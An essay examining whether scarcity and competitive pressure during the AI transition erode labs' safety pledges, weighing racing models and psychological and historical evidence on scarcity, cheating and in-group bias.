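# Does Scarcity During the AI Transition Erode Commitments to Safety and Restraint?

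## What kinds of scarcity are meant, and what might they erode?

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over a large share of economic, scientific and military work. For this period, companies and governments have promised to test systems before release, protect them from theft, and hold back any that prove too dangerous. Keeping these promises takes money, computing power and time. Many people who work on AI safety fear that developers will abandon these promises when these resources run short or a rival threatens to win. Their fear rests on an older, more general idea that scarcity weakens restraint, meaning the willingness to forgo a gain because of the harm or risk to others. Psychologists, economic historians and students of arms races have all examined versions of this idea, mostly without considering AI.

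A hypothetical frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, has promised to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fall behind what the models can do. (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a promise by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.) In March, the hypothetical lab's tests show that its newest model can help with something dangerous, and the engineers need four more months to finish the safeguards. The same week, the managers hear that a competitor will release a stronger model in May, and they decide to continue training.

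Blaming scarcity for the broken promise leaves open several possibilities. The lab may have lacked the money to finish the safeguards sooner. It may have had plenty of money but managers who could not bear to come second. The rumour about May could also have been false. A large grant would fix the money problem but might do nothing about the fear of coming second.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Material scarcity means having less of a usable resource than one needs, and more supply ends it. The resource may be money, food, energy or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models).

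Positional scarcity exists because only one or a few competitors can win, however rich they all are. Even if every lab's compute doubled, only one lab could be first.

Perceived scarcity is the belief that there is not enough of something, whether or not that is true. The managers who heard a false rumour acted as they would have if it had been true.

Competitive pressure is the loss an actor can expect if it moves more slowly or spends more on safety than its rivals. A company can face this pressure even in a market with room for ten sellers, because it can still lose customers. When only one party can win, the same delay leads to a far larger expected loss.

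Anthropic's finances and prospectus suggest that a company can face pressure from rivals without being short of money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier, and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on compute bought at high prices under short-term contracts, so it had plenty of money but was short of cheap compute. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it also told prospective investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Companies have legal reasons to spell out dangers in a prospectus, so this is weaker evidence of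 the managers' fears than it may look, but it does show that the company still reported competitive pressure despite record revenue. Conversely, a university group whose grant shrinks by half has a material shortage but may have no rival.

It is unclear how far the AI race is winner-take-all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what the first company to build a technology can gain: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to hardware, data and talent if those become scarce. Early access would turn a positional lead into a material advantage. But the paper also notes that latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait until the market and regulations are clearer, and that AI may be a race with no finish line, in which companies just try to stay ahead. If so, some of the positional scarcity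 in AI is perceived scarcity, which could still do harm because people race for prizes they believe in.

### What could give way

The broadest thing scarcity might erode is the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering. It can shrink into parochialism, the favouring of one's own group over outsiders. Scarcity might also erode everyday safety norms, such as waiting for a second test or reporting a near miss. Nobody formally announces these norms, so they can lapse without an announcement.

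A voluntary public pledge can be unilateral, binding a party whatever its rivals do, or conditional, binding it only while others keep to the same or a similar rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is partly conditional. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it first confirms the change in risk and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Using such a clause does not break the pledge, so any erosion would have happened earlier, when the party added the clause to a pledge that had lacked it.

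Binding laws and treaties differ from pledges in who must agree to a change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with a trust that helps govern the company. Rivals and governments have no vote on these amendments, whereas a company cannot amend a statute on its own. Anthropic (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that have begun to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* around its legal obligations in California and Europe, while its separate Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law.

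Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. A lab whose staff care about a very wide range of people may still cut its testing because a rival is close, and an engineer who cares only about their own group may follow every checklist. If an experiment finds that students cheat more when they feel poor, that is evidence about everyday norms but only weak evidence about treaties.

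### Four routes from scarcity to erosion

Scarcity might change people's state of mind. Psychologists have proposed that it causes "tunnelling", in which people focus on the scarce resource and neglect everything else. An engineer tunnelling on a Friday deadline would forget the safety check rather than weigh it and decide to skip it.

A tighter budget can erode a commitment to safety even if everyone thinks as clearly as before. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and gives 20 to safety research. If its supply falls to 60 units, it may need 55 to keep its products running, which leaves 5 for safety research.

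When incentives change, the lab still has the resources for the safety work and knows that it needs doing, but each month of delay for that work now gives someone else customers, staff or a military advantage.

Selection can lower average caution even if no lab changes its behavior. Suppose there are five careful labs and five careless ones, and all of them keep their habits. The careful labs release later, sell less and raise less money, and after some years only two of them are still at the frontier, so average caution there has fallen although no one broke a promise. The same can happen inside one company if cautious people resign. Anthropic used an argument of this type for its revised policy, saying that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Expected selection also acts as an incentive, because a lab that foresees losing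 its place at the frontier has a reason to become less careful now.

The routes predict different things, at least on paper.

| Route | If the lab gets more money and compute | If one rule binds every rival | If one follows a single lab over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Caution returns only if people also feel the relief | Little change, unless the rule calms people down | Lapses spread even to decisions where cutting corners gains nothing |
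| Tighter budget | Safety work recovers | Safety work stays low | Safety shrinks along with other spending |
| Changed incentive | Little change; the money may go into speed | Safety work recovers | Caution drops when a rival closes in |
| Selection | Careful labs survive if the money reaches them | The weeding-out stops, but lost labs do not come back | The lab stays as it was while the mix of labs changes |

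The third column describes a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competitor. It is the most informative test of the four routes, but nobody has yet run it on a large scale for frontier AI.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the externality

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of the incentive route. Two labs each choose whether to be careful or to cut safety. The payoffs below are one lab's, with invented numbers, and the rival's are symmetric.

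| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Lab cuts safety | 5 | 1 |

If the rival is careful with probability p, then on average being careful is worth 3p and cutting safety is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is larger for any p. The rival reasons the same way, so both labs cut safety and get 1 each, even if neither is malicious or short of money. If both had been careful, each would have got 3.

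Now suppose courts make careless labs pay for the harm they do, and the 5 falls to 2. Cutting safety is then worth 1 + p, so being careful is the better choice when p is above one half. The dilemma becomes a problem of trust, in which a conditional commitment can work. Askell and colleagues base their analysis on a table of this form, where each company's choice depends on how much it trusts the other and how it values the four possible outcomes. They warn that looking at a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward good faith and punish bad faith. Formal models of AI races go further by letting each lab choose its level of safety.

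Karnofsky (2026) argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the Anthropic revision whose drafting he led, that the dilemma does not fit today's AI race because some companies close behind the leaders would see another lab's pause as an opportunity. That alone does not refute the model, which already includes the temptation to exploit a careful rival as the 5 in the table. The model fails if some company prefers an all-out race even to mutual care. Such a company would not agree to be careful in exchange for its rivals doing the same, and only an outside rule could restrain it.

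An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. The risk fell on the people in the cars, who were customers, but also on pedestrians, who had bought nothing and could not punish the company by shopping elsewhere. An actor's hazard externality is the part of the risk created by its speed that falls on others. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have made the companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Writing in 2019, before the laws named above, they judged those forces weaker in AI.

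### Reasons to expect the opposite

Threat can tighten norms. A ship's crew obeys orders more strictly in a storm than in harbour, and a lab that fears an accident or an enemy may run more checks and tolerate fewer lapses. If this is right, people should enforce rules more strictly as danger rises. But this may not protect outsiders, because a group can become stricter with its own members while growing indifferent to everyone else.

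Scarcity can also make parties seek agreement, because racing is expensive. In the version of the game where care is the better choice when p is above ½, suppose scarcity lowers the value of an all-out race from 1 to 0.5. Cutting safety is then worth 0.5 + 1.5p, and the threshold for care falls to p = ⅓, so the labs need less trust to hold back. If this is right, we would expect limits to appear when budgets are strained, and the parties to say that they want to save money.

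Finally, a commitment may change because it was badly designed. Karnofsky gives this as the main reason for Anthropic's revision. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds would have obliged the company to pause alone, and Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed. A rule that gives a company such strong reasons not to measure honestly can do harm even while everybody obeys it. But pausing alone would have hurt Anthropic so much largely because rivals would have carried on, so design and competition are hard to separate in this case. A change is most clearly a real redesign if a lab with no rivals would have made it too.

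### Effect sizes, correlation and cause

Experimenters usually report how much scarcity matters as an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary; g also corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group when d is 0.2 and about 79% when d is 0.8, compared with 50% when there is no effect.

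An effect size is evidence of cause only if the comparison is fair. If poorer companies have more accidents, poverty may have led to the accidents, the accidents may have drained the money, or bad managers may have caused both. Experimenters address this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before the experiment starts. Researchers can't bankrupt frontier labs at random, so those who study companies and whole societies look for outside shocks, such as a failed harvest or a collapse in prices, that hit some and spare others for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. Even then, it can be hard to tell how a shock had its effect, since a drought both reduces food supplies and makes people afraid of their neighbours.

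## Does having too little make people less honest or less careful?

The best-known account of how scarcity changes people's state of mind is scarcity theory, which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out in their 2013 book *Scarcity*. They argue that a shortage, whether of money, food or time, creates its own mindset in anyone who experiences it, so a comfortable person who suddenly ran short would make the same mistakes as a poor one.

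The theory has two parts. The first is a tax on mental bandwidth, meaning that people who keep worrying about a shortage have less capacity left for other things. *Scarcity* and later work divide this bandwidth into cognitive capacity and executive control. *Understanding the impact of exposure to adverse socioeconomic conditions on chronic stress* defines cognitive capacity as what people use to solve problems, retain information and reason logically, and executive control as what they use to plan, direct their attention, and start or stop an action. The second part is tunnelling, in which people focus on the scarce resource and neglect other things. This focus should also make them better at managing that resource. A family might stretch its food budget skilfully but overlook the interest rate on a loan.

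### The Angry Blueberries game

Most of the direct evidence for tunnelling comes from a 2012 paper by Mullainathan, Shafir and Anuj Shah. In its central experiment, 68 people played Angry Blueberries, a computer game in which players shoot blueberries at targets. Each level had seven targets worth one point each, with three bonus points for clearing them all, and each point improved a player's chance of winning a raffle. The researchers randomly assigned players to be "rich", with 150 shots (15 per level), or "poor", with 30 shots (3 per level). Players had to fire at least once on each level and could then move on whenever they liked.

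Some players in each group could also borrow. Each shot beyond their allotment for a level took two from their total budget, an interest rate of 100%. A poor player who fired five times on the first level would use three regular shots and two borrowed ones that counted double, for a total of seven, and have 23 left instead of 25.

Among players of the game who could not borrow, the poor aimed for longer and earned 2.31 points per shot, against 1.67 for the rich. Among players who could borrow, the poor borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich 2%, and the borrowing hurt the poor players' scores. Shah and colleagues attributed both results to tunnelling, in which the poor players concentrated so hard on the current level that they overlooked the downside of borrowing. They saw the careful aiming as the benefit of tunnelling and the borrowing as the harm.

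Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* and showed that the rules of the game explain both results without any change in attention. Early shots earn more because more targets are still standing. Players averaged 2.81 points on their first shot of a level and 1.80 on their third, and rich players averaged only 0.69 on their fifteenth. Poor players who could not borrow never fired those later shots, so their average was higher. On the first three shots, which both groups could fire, the poor averaged 2.63 points and the rich 2.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sixty-eight players are too few to prove that the two groups shoot equally well, but Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a final sample of 974, and those data show no meaningful difference on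 the first three shots.

The poor also borrowed more because they had more chances to. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for a level, which happened to the poor on 45% of levels and to the rich on 2%. When they could borrow, the poor did so 69% of the time and the rich every time. Borrowing was a bad choice for both groups, because a fourth shot would usually earn less than the 1.80 points of a third, and repaying it took two shots that could have earned about 2.8 points each at the start of new levels.

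So few rich players had the chance to borrow that those who did may have been unusual. To give both groups the same number of chances, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new version with 174 players. On each of the first ten levels, everyone could give up shots to insure a separate field of pineapples against a drought, which had a 50% chance of destroying it. Eight of the ten policies were worth more on average than the shots given up for them, and two were scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor should have bought fewer of the good policies. They bought 4.74 on average and the rich 4.92, close enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence, and the poor fell for fewer scams. This experiment also has weaknesses, because the researchers recruited players online, got fewer than the 200 they had planned, and departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. But their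 criticism of the 2012 paper does not depend on this experiment.

Several experiments support the less worrying half of the tunnelling theory, which is that people pay more attention to whatever they are short of. In one that tho Pesch and colleagues describe, people with a small budget for a restaurant meal spent more of their time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount, but they were no less likely to ask for the discount. Nobody seems to have shown the other half, that scarcity makes people neglect something useful when they face the same task as everyone else. It is also hard to see how anyone could refute the theory in its present form, because nobody has defined what lies inside the tunnel. Any good decision by a poor person can therefore count as focus and any bad one as neglect.

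Scarcity changed what the players did mainly by changing the choices they faced. The same could happen in a company. Suppose that two labs both skip a safety test 70% of the time when they run out of compute before a launch. If one runs out before 45 launches in 100 and the other before 2, the poorer lab will skip about 31 tests per 100 launches and the richer lab one or two, although their managers are equally careful. Teaching the poorer lab's staff to pay attention would not help much, but reserving compute for the tests in advance would. Angry Blueberries is now better evidence for the tighter budget than for the changed state of mind, two of the four routes from scarcity to erosion.

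### Worry, thinking and risk

The bandwidth tax has better support. De Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024) conducted a meta-analysis, *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*. The link between financial scarcity and worse cognitive performance did not depend on the type of mental task, and once they controlled for education, it was larger in studies that went beyond simple correlation. That is some reason to think that money trouble impairs thinking, and not just the other way round.

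Researchers still disagree about when scarcity impairs thinking. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* reports that people who felt they had less than they needed were worse at planning, paying attention and controlling themselves, but they were surveyed only once, so their poor self-control may have come first. It also suggests a reason why other studies found no effect. Many of them compared people before and after payday, and a shortage may be less distracting if people know when it will end. If so, a lab waiting for chips with a firm delivery date should suffer less than one that does not know whether it will survive the year. Some other scarcity findings have failed to replicate, including the opening study of the 2012 paper. O'Donnell and colleagues audited the wider field in 2021, but Shah and colleagues replied that the audit mischaracterised it.

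Even if scarcity does reduce people's mental bandwidth, it need not make them dishonest. If honesty is most people's first impulse and lying takes effort, distracted people should lie less. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* cites experiments in which people became more honest under time pressure or while distracted by a second task. A rival theory, with its own evidence, is that lying comes naturally and honesty takes effort. *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists* reports that self-interest distorted people's moral judgements by about the same amount whether or not the experimenters limited their mental resources. So a harried engineer may well forget a test without being any more willing to fake one.

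It is also unclear whether people who feel poor take more risks. Many researchers have linked scarcity to impulsive, risky choices, but Liang, Fan and Yang (2023), in *To Take a Risk or Not*, found the opposite in 213 Chinese undergraduates. After writing about times when they had lacked something, 47.9% of students chose a certain 20 yuan over gambles with the same average payout, compared with 29.8% of students who had written about ordinary events. But according to the published averages from a check on the method, the students who had recalled scarcity felt less of it than the others did (4.45 against 5.33 on a seven-point scale). Either those averages contain a mistake or the exercise did not work as intended, so the study is weak evidence that scarcity makes people cautious.

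### Do people who are short of something cheat more?

Experimenters have tested honesty more directly. In a common design, participants roll a die in private and report the result, and higher numbers earn more money. Experimenters can't identify individual liars, but if far more than a sixth of a group report the highest number, some of them must be lying.

*Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies of cheating and similar conduct, with 6,921 participants in total. It separated acute shortages, such as a missed meal or a small payment in an experiment, from the lasting shortage that comes with low social class. A positive effect size (g) means that people with less behaved worse.

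| Kind of scarcity | Studies | People | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, all studies | 21 | 3,136 | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.54 |
| Financial, without outliers | 15 | 2,252 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| Physiological (hunger or thirst) | 9 | 686 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.61 |
| Reminders of scarcity | 3 | 575 | 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| Low social class | 11 | 2,524 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 |

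Financial scarcity had a small effect, and lower social class made practically no difference. Elbæk and colleagues concluded that acute scarcity makes people somewhat less honest and that chronic scarcity does not.

The financial figure is hard to interpret because the category covers both poverty and inequality. In many of the experiments, the "poor" participants had enough for the task but less than someone else. Sharma and colleagues, whose 2014 experiments are included in the analysis, found that people who felt financially deprived cheated more and judged cheating less harshly, but the effect vanished when they learned that cheating could not relieve the deprivation. Feeling deprived seems to have given them an excuse to cheat. Some of the 0.24 may therefore reflect resentment at having less than others, which is closer to rivalry than to material scarcity.

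The analysis also included work by Francesca Gino, a prominent researcher on dishonesty. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, which Gino denies, and revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. The misconduct findings concerned other papers, but they are a good reason to check how much of the scarcity result comes from Gino's data. The headline figure uses none of it. Elbæk and colleagues left out one paper by Gino and Lamar Pierce because they could not get the data. In 2021, before the scandal, they dropped two more of Gino's papers and two by other researchers, only because the results lay far from the rest. With those four papers included, the financial effect is 0.26 but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). So the finding that money shortages increase cheating holds without Gino's data, but it depends on the decision to drop outliers.

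Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. Elbæk and colleagues calculated that studies with significant positive results would have to be about seven times as likely to be published as other studies for the overall effect to be zero. They thought this unlikely because 26 of their 44 studies did not find a significant positive effect, but they acknowledged that earlier research on publication bias makes a ratio of seven quite plausible.

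The hunger result seems less general than it first appears, although it looks the strongest in the table. In experiments by Yam and colleagues, hungry and thirsty people cheated more than other participants for food or drink, but less for other prizes. The category also includes a comparison of maltreated five-year-olds with other five-year-olds, and the two groups differed in much more than how much they had eaten. When Elbæk and colleagues counted every effect the studies reported, rather than one per study, the estimated effect of physiological scarcity fell from 0.39 to 0.12, with a confidence interval that included zero.

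No journal seems to have published the meta-analysis since 2021, and Elbæk has changed his mind about its main finding. In Aarhus University Research Foundation's *Resource scarcity does not make your cheat*, he says his later experiments, which used better methods, found no increase in cheating under acute scarcity. One of them measured blood glucose to confirm that participants were hungry. Aarhus University's *Honestly hungry* describes this laboratory experiment as well-powered, meaning it had enough participants to detect an effect of the expected size, and reports that hunger neither increased nor decreased cheating for money.

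An experiment on money had a similar result. Børsting and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Constraints Lead to Biased Attention but Decrease Unethical Behavior*, tracked people's eyes during a task in which they could earn more by cheating. Those whom the researchers had made short of money looked more at the tempting, high-paying options but cheated less than the others. The study's 2023 preprint reports only 60 participants, so it is safer to conclude that the shortage didn't make people more dishonest than that it made them more honest. *Does resource scarcity increase self-serving dishonesty* compared data from more than 44,000 people in 47 countries and found that people in poorer countries were no more inclined to cheat for their own benefit. In a separate survey, most of the 658 respondents wrongly expected people in poorer countries to be more inclined to cheat.

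The newer and better tests should count for more than the older average, and they suggest that having too little has little or no effect on whether people cheat for small sums. The common belief that it does could still do harm, because a lab that assumes a struggling rival must be cutting corners may feel entitled to do the same.

### Who pays to enforce a norm?

People also uphold norms by punishing those who break them, usually at some loss to themselves. An engineer who reports a colleague for skipping a test may lose a friend or a promotion. *When resources run short* (Liang and Li, 2026) tested whether scarcity makes people less willing to accept such losses. Seventy students saw how one person had split 100 tokens with another, and could spend up to 30 of their own tokens to punish the person who had made the split, who lost three tokens for each one spent. The experimenters had invented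 the splits, but the students believed they were real. Every student played twice, once with a participation fee of 3 yuan (30 tokens) and once with a fee of 15 yuan (150 tokens).

The students spent almost a fifth less on punishment when they had the small fee (an average of 7.00 tokens) than when they had the large one (8.59). The gap grew as the splits became more unfair. But with either fee, they punished a 90:10 split more heavily than a 60:40 split, so being short of money had not stopped them from noticing unfairness. A second experiment with 41 students, tested twice over two months, showed the same pattern.

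Liang and Li warn that this may partly be an ordinary income effect. People with less money buy less of most things, and students in this experiment had to pay to punish. Spending all 30 tokens cost a student 3 yuan, which was equal to the small fee but only a fifth of the large one. A student could respond to that difference without any special mindset. The difference in punishment was also no longer statistically significant when Liang and Li used only the first condition that each student played. They suggest that the smaller groups may explain this, but some students may also have held back because 30 tokens felt small after 150.

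Even an income effect would matter to a company, because people who can't afford to lose their jobs will report fewer violations, whatever their state of mind. But an income effect suggests a more practical remedy. A company or a government can make reporting less risky, for instance by protecting whistleblowers, and this should help even if staff feel as poor as before.

### From students to executives

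None of these experiments tested executives. Most participants in the meta-analysis were students or members of online panels, and the players in the 2026 blueberry experiment earned an average bonus of $3.20. Someone deciding whether to delay a new AI model may have a career and many millions of dollars at stake. Larger sums make cheating more tempting, but executives also have more to lose and more people watching them, so it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the danger.

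Someone who lies in a cheating game keeps the money, whereas an engineer who hides a bad test result mainly helps the company. Psychologists call acts like the engineer's unethical pro-organizational behavior. In *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a distinct kind of conduct that goes beyond an employee's formal role. Scarcity may affect it differently from cheating for oneself. Elbæk and colleagues describe experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which people of lower social class behaved less ethically than others only when someone else stood to benefit. If a shortage at work has a similar effect, staff who would never fake an expense claim might still fake a safety report to save their colleagues' jobs. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to be too reassured by the null results on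 die rolls.

Weakening a safety commitment often involves no lying. Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause and gave its reasons. Experiments on secret cheating are of little use for understanding such decisions. One exception may be Sharma and colleagues' finding that deprivation leads people to cheat by giving them an excuse. Managers who must defend a decision to a board need good excuses more than students do, and a shortage of money is easy to defend as a reason.

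An organisation can also weaken or amplify the effects of scarcity on its members. Suppose any one of five reviewers can stop a dangerous launch, and each has an independent 30% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If scarcity made each reviewer a sixth less likely to object, roughly the drop in Liang and Li's first experiment, that chance would fall to 76%. If instead the reviewers were as likely to object as before, but the company saved money by keeping only two of them, it would fall to 51%.

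## Do hard times narrow the circle of those whose interests count?

Hard times could shrink people's moral circles even if, as the better experiments suggest, running short of money does not make them cheat more, because an honest person can still care about very few others. This matters for the AI transition because most of the people a careless lab puts at risk are strangers to its staff, and many live in other countries.

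### How large is a moral circle?

A common measure of how far people extend moral concern is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published in 2016. Participants place 30 entities, from relatives and friends to members of other groups, villains, animals and plants, on a diagram of nested rings. An entity scores 3 in the innermost ring, 2 in the next, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, so totals run from 0 to 90. People with higher totals volunteer more. But the total doesn't show whom a person cares about. Someone who places whales near the centre and foreigners outside can get the same total as someone who does the reverse.

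Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave this scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.9, and only about 4% of the variation lay between countries. Within a country, people who trusted others more had larger circles, and people who saw a wide gap between the richest and the poorest had smaller ones. But circles were no smaller in countries that were actually poorer or more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. People's sense of their own rank in society did not predict the size of their circles either.

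Even the significant results are tiny. Each additional unit of trust was associated with a score 0.88 points higher, and each additional unit of perceived wealth gap with a score 0.53 points lower, on a scale with a standard deviation of 13. Countries whose participants were more trusting did not have significantly larger circles. Kirkland and colleagues also point out that causation could run the other way, since people who care about more beings may find it easier to trust strangers.

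A larger survey seems at first to contradict the idea that having less narrows people's concern. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analyzed answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants placed themselves on a ladder with the best-off people in their country at the top. Those on the lower rungs reported caring more about being moral, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A person one standard deviation lower on the ladder scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a measure of how central morality was to their identity, and 0.08 higher on how much they would give to charity in a hypothetical case.

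The data barely support the paper's summary when it also says that people of low status had larger moral circles. In the full sample, the coefficient relating status to circle size was 0.01, which means that people of lower status had very slightly smaller circles. In the 28 nationally representative samples it was −0.02, which means they had very slightly larger ones. People in more unequal countries had somewhat larger circles in the full sample, but the representative samples showed no significant difference.

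The two surveys' results therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. In both, people's place in society was almost unrelated to how many beings they cared about. Political outlook is a much better predictor. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of −0.34 between conservatism and identifying with all humanity, among more than 14,000 people. Conservatives identified more strongly with their country.

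Both surveys also compare people who have more with people who have less at a single moment. But hard times involve a loss, and someone who has just lost a job may react differently from someone who has always been poor.

### Scarcity and the perception of race

Experiments can create scarcity, or at least the perception of it. Krosch and Amodio (2019), in *Scarcity disrupts neural encoding of Black faces*, asked 71 American students, nearly all of them White, to decide how much money each of 150 strangers deserved. The students saw only the strangers' faces, half of them Black and half White, and could give each person up to $10. The researchers first told some students that they could have had up to $100 to give, but that a computer had assigned them $10. They told the rest that $10 was the maximum. Both groups had the same amount to give, so they differed only in how scarce the money seemed.

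Electrodes recorded a brain response that normally peaks about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a face. In the students who felt short of money, it came 2.5 milliseconds later for Black faces than for White ones, compared with a difference of 0.2 milliseconds in the other students. Krosch and Amodio interpret the delay as a sign that the brain was processing Black faces less thoroughly. In a second experiment, with 30 White students in a brain scanner, scarcity also reduced activity in a face-sensitive region when the students looked at Black faces.

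But the students in the first experiment who felt short of money did not give Black recipients any less. The evidence for discrimination is statistical and indirect. Scarcity lengthened the delay, and students with longer delays favoured White recipients. The second step is only a correlation, and something else about those students may explain it. In four earlier experiments, published by Krosch and Amodio in 2014, scarcity made participants more likely to see a mixed-race face as Black and to picture Black faces as darker. Other people then gave less money to the faces that participants had pictured under scarcity.

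These experiments are decent evidence that a feeling of shortage changes how White Americans perceive Black Americans, and weaker evidence that it changes how they treat them. Generalising from them to groups without that history would be risky. Hardship may also reduce sympathy for victims of other kinds of prejudice. *COVID-19—Related Assault on Asians* reports that economic hardship in the United States and India predicted less support for compensating victims of anti-Asian assaults and punishing the attackers.

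### Farmers before and after the harvest

In *The Effect of Financial Constraints on In-Group Bias*, Boonmanunt and Meier (2020) studied 568 rice farmers in north-eastern Thailand, who harvest once a year. The researchers randomly chose 24 villages to visit before the 2017 harvest and another 24 to visit after it. Average monthly household income was 11,533 baht in the group visited before the harvest and 42,442 baht in the group visited after.

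The farmers played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could keep 40 baht or pass it to a partner, who received double. Half the farmers had partners from their own village and half from another. In a second game, onlookers could pay to punish players who had kept their money. In a third, farmers chose how to divide 100 baht between themselves and someone else.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
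|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with own village | 47% | 52% |
| Cooperated with another village | 39% | 38% |
| Punishment of a selfish player from own village | 3.74 baht | 3.02 baht |
| Punishment of a selfish player from another village | 4.36 baht | 5.34 baht |
| Gift to someone from own village | 37.34 baht | 36.76 baht |
| Gift to someone from another village | 33.06 baht | 32.45 baht |

Boonmanunt and Meier's conclusion that favouritism in cooperation and punishment existed only after the harvest, when the farmers were better off, is too strong. The gap in cooperation was 8 percentage points before the harvest, which could easily be chance, and 14 points after it, which probably was not. But the change between the two was not statistically significant, as Boonmanunt and Meier acknowledge. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the margin of error on that change at about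 16 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The farmers also gave about 4 baht more to their own villagers in both seasons. The safest reading is that being poorer did not noticeably make these farmers more parochial.

In *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, Aksoy and Palma (2019) report a clearer result from Guatemala. They tested the same coffee farmers in an isolated village twice, first in the lean months and then during the harvest. During the harvest, the farmers favoured people from their own village, both when they could cheat on someone else's behalf and when they divided money. In the lean months they showed no such favouritism. One weakness is that everyone played the lean-season games first, so the farmers may have played differently at harvest because they already knew the games.

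Bartoš, in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, also tested the same people in two seasons, in this case Afghan subsistence farmers. They shared about as much in the lean season as after the harvest, but they did less to make others share. Similarly, the Chinese students spent less on punishing unfair splits when they had less money. The farmers may have cared just as much about fairness in the lean season, since people who expect to need leniency themselves have a good reason to show it.

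### Why the results conflict

Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) report in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* that most experiments still find that scarcity increases parochialism. In one study they describe, people who felt short of money preferred local charities to international ones. Civai and colleagues also try to explain why the farmers were different.

In their account, tunnelling and mental strain make people who are short of something rely on habits and quick rules. Whether they then become more generous depends on whether generosity would help them get what they lack. A survey during the first pandemic lockdowns fits this idea. People who mainly missed their freedom were less willing to stay indoors to shorten the lockdown for everyone, while people who mainly missed company were more willing.

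Rice farmers in neighbouring villages live through the same lean season and know what to expect of each other. A farmer who helps the next village in September may need its help the following year, so a shortage gives both sides a reason to cooperate. People in a more diverse society, or those asked to give to a charity on another continent, are less sure that a stranger would return the favour, and Civai and colleagues argue that they then protect what they have. They also cite a computer model of farmers who share irrigation water, in which scarcity damaged cooperation most when the farmers were unequal. The richer farmers could afford to ignore the penalties for taking too much, and the poorer ones copied them.

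The explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit results that were already known. The farmers also differed from the students in other ways. Their shortage was real, came every year and had a known end, whereas the students had been short for only a few minutes, and of money that was never theirs. Nobody seems to have randomly varied how much two groups have in common and then made both poorer. The first step of the explanation also relies partly on tunnelling, and the best-known evidence for tunnelling has not held up well.

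### Bad weather and violence

Historians and economists can study much harsher shortages than any experimenter could impose. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama collected records of 1,366 persecutions of Jews, including expulsions and violence, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They compared these with reconstructed temperatures for April to September, when grain grows. Cold weather is an outside shock because prejudice can't cause it.

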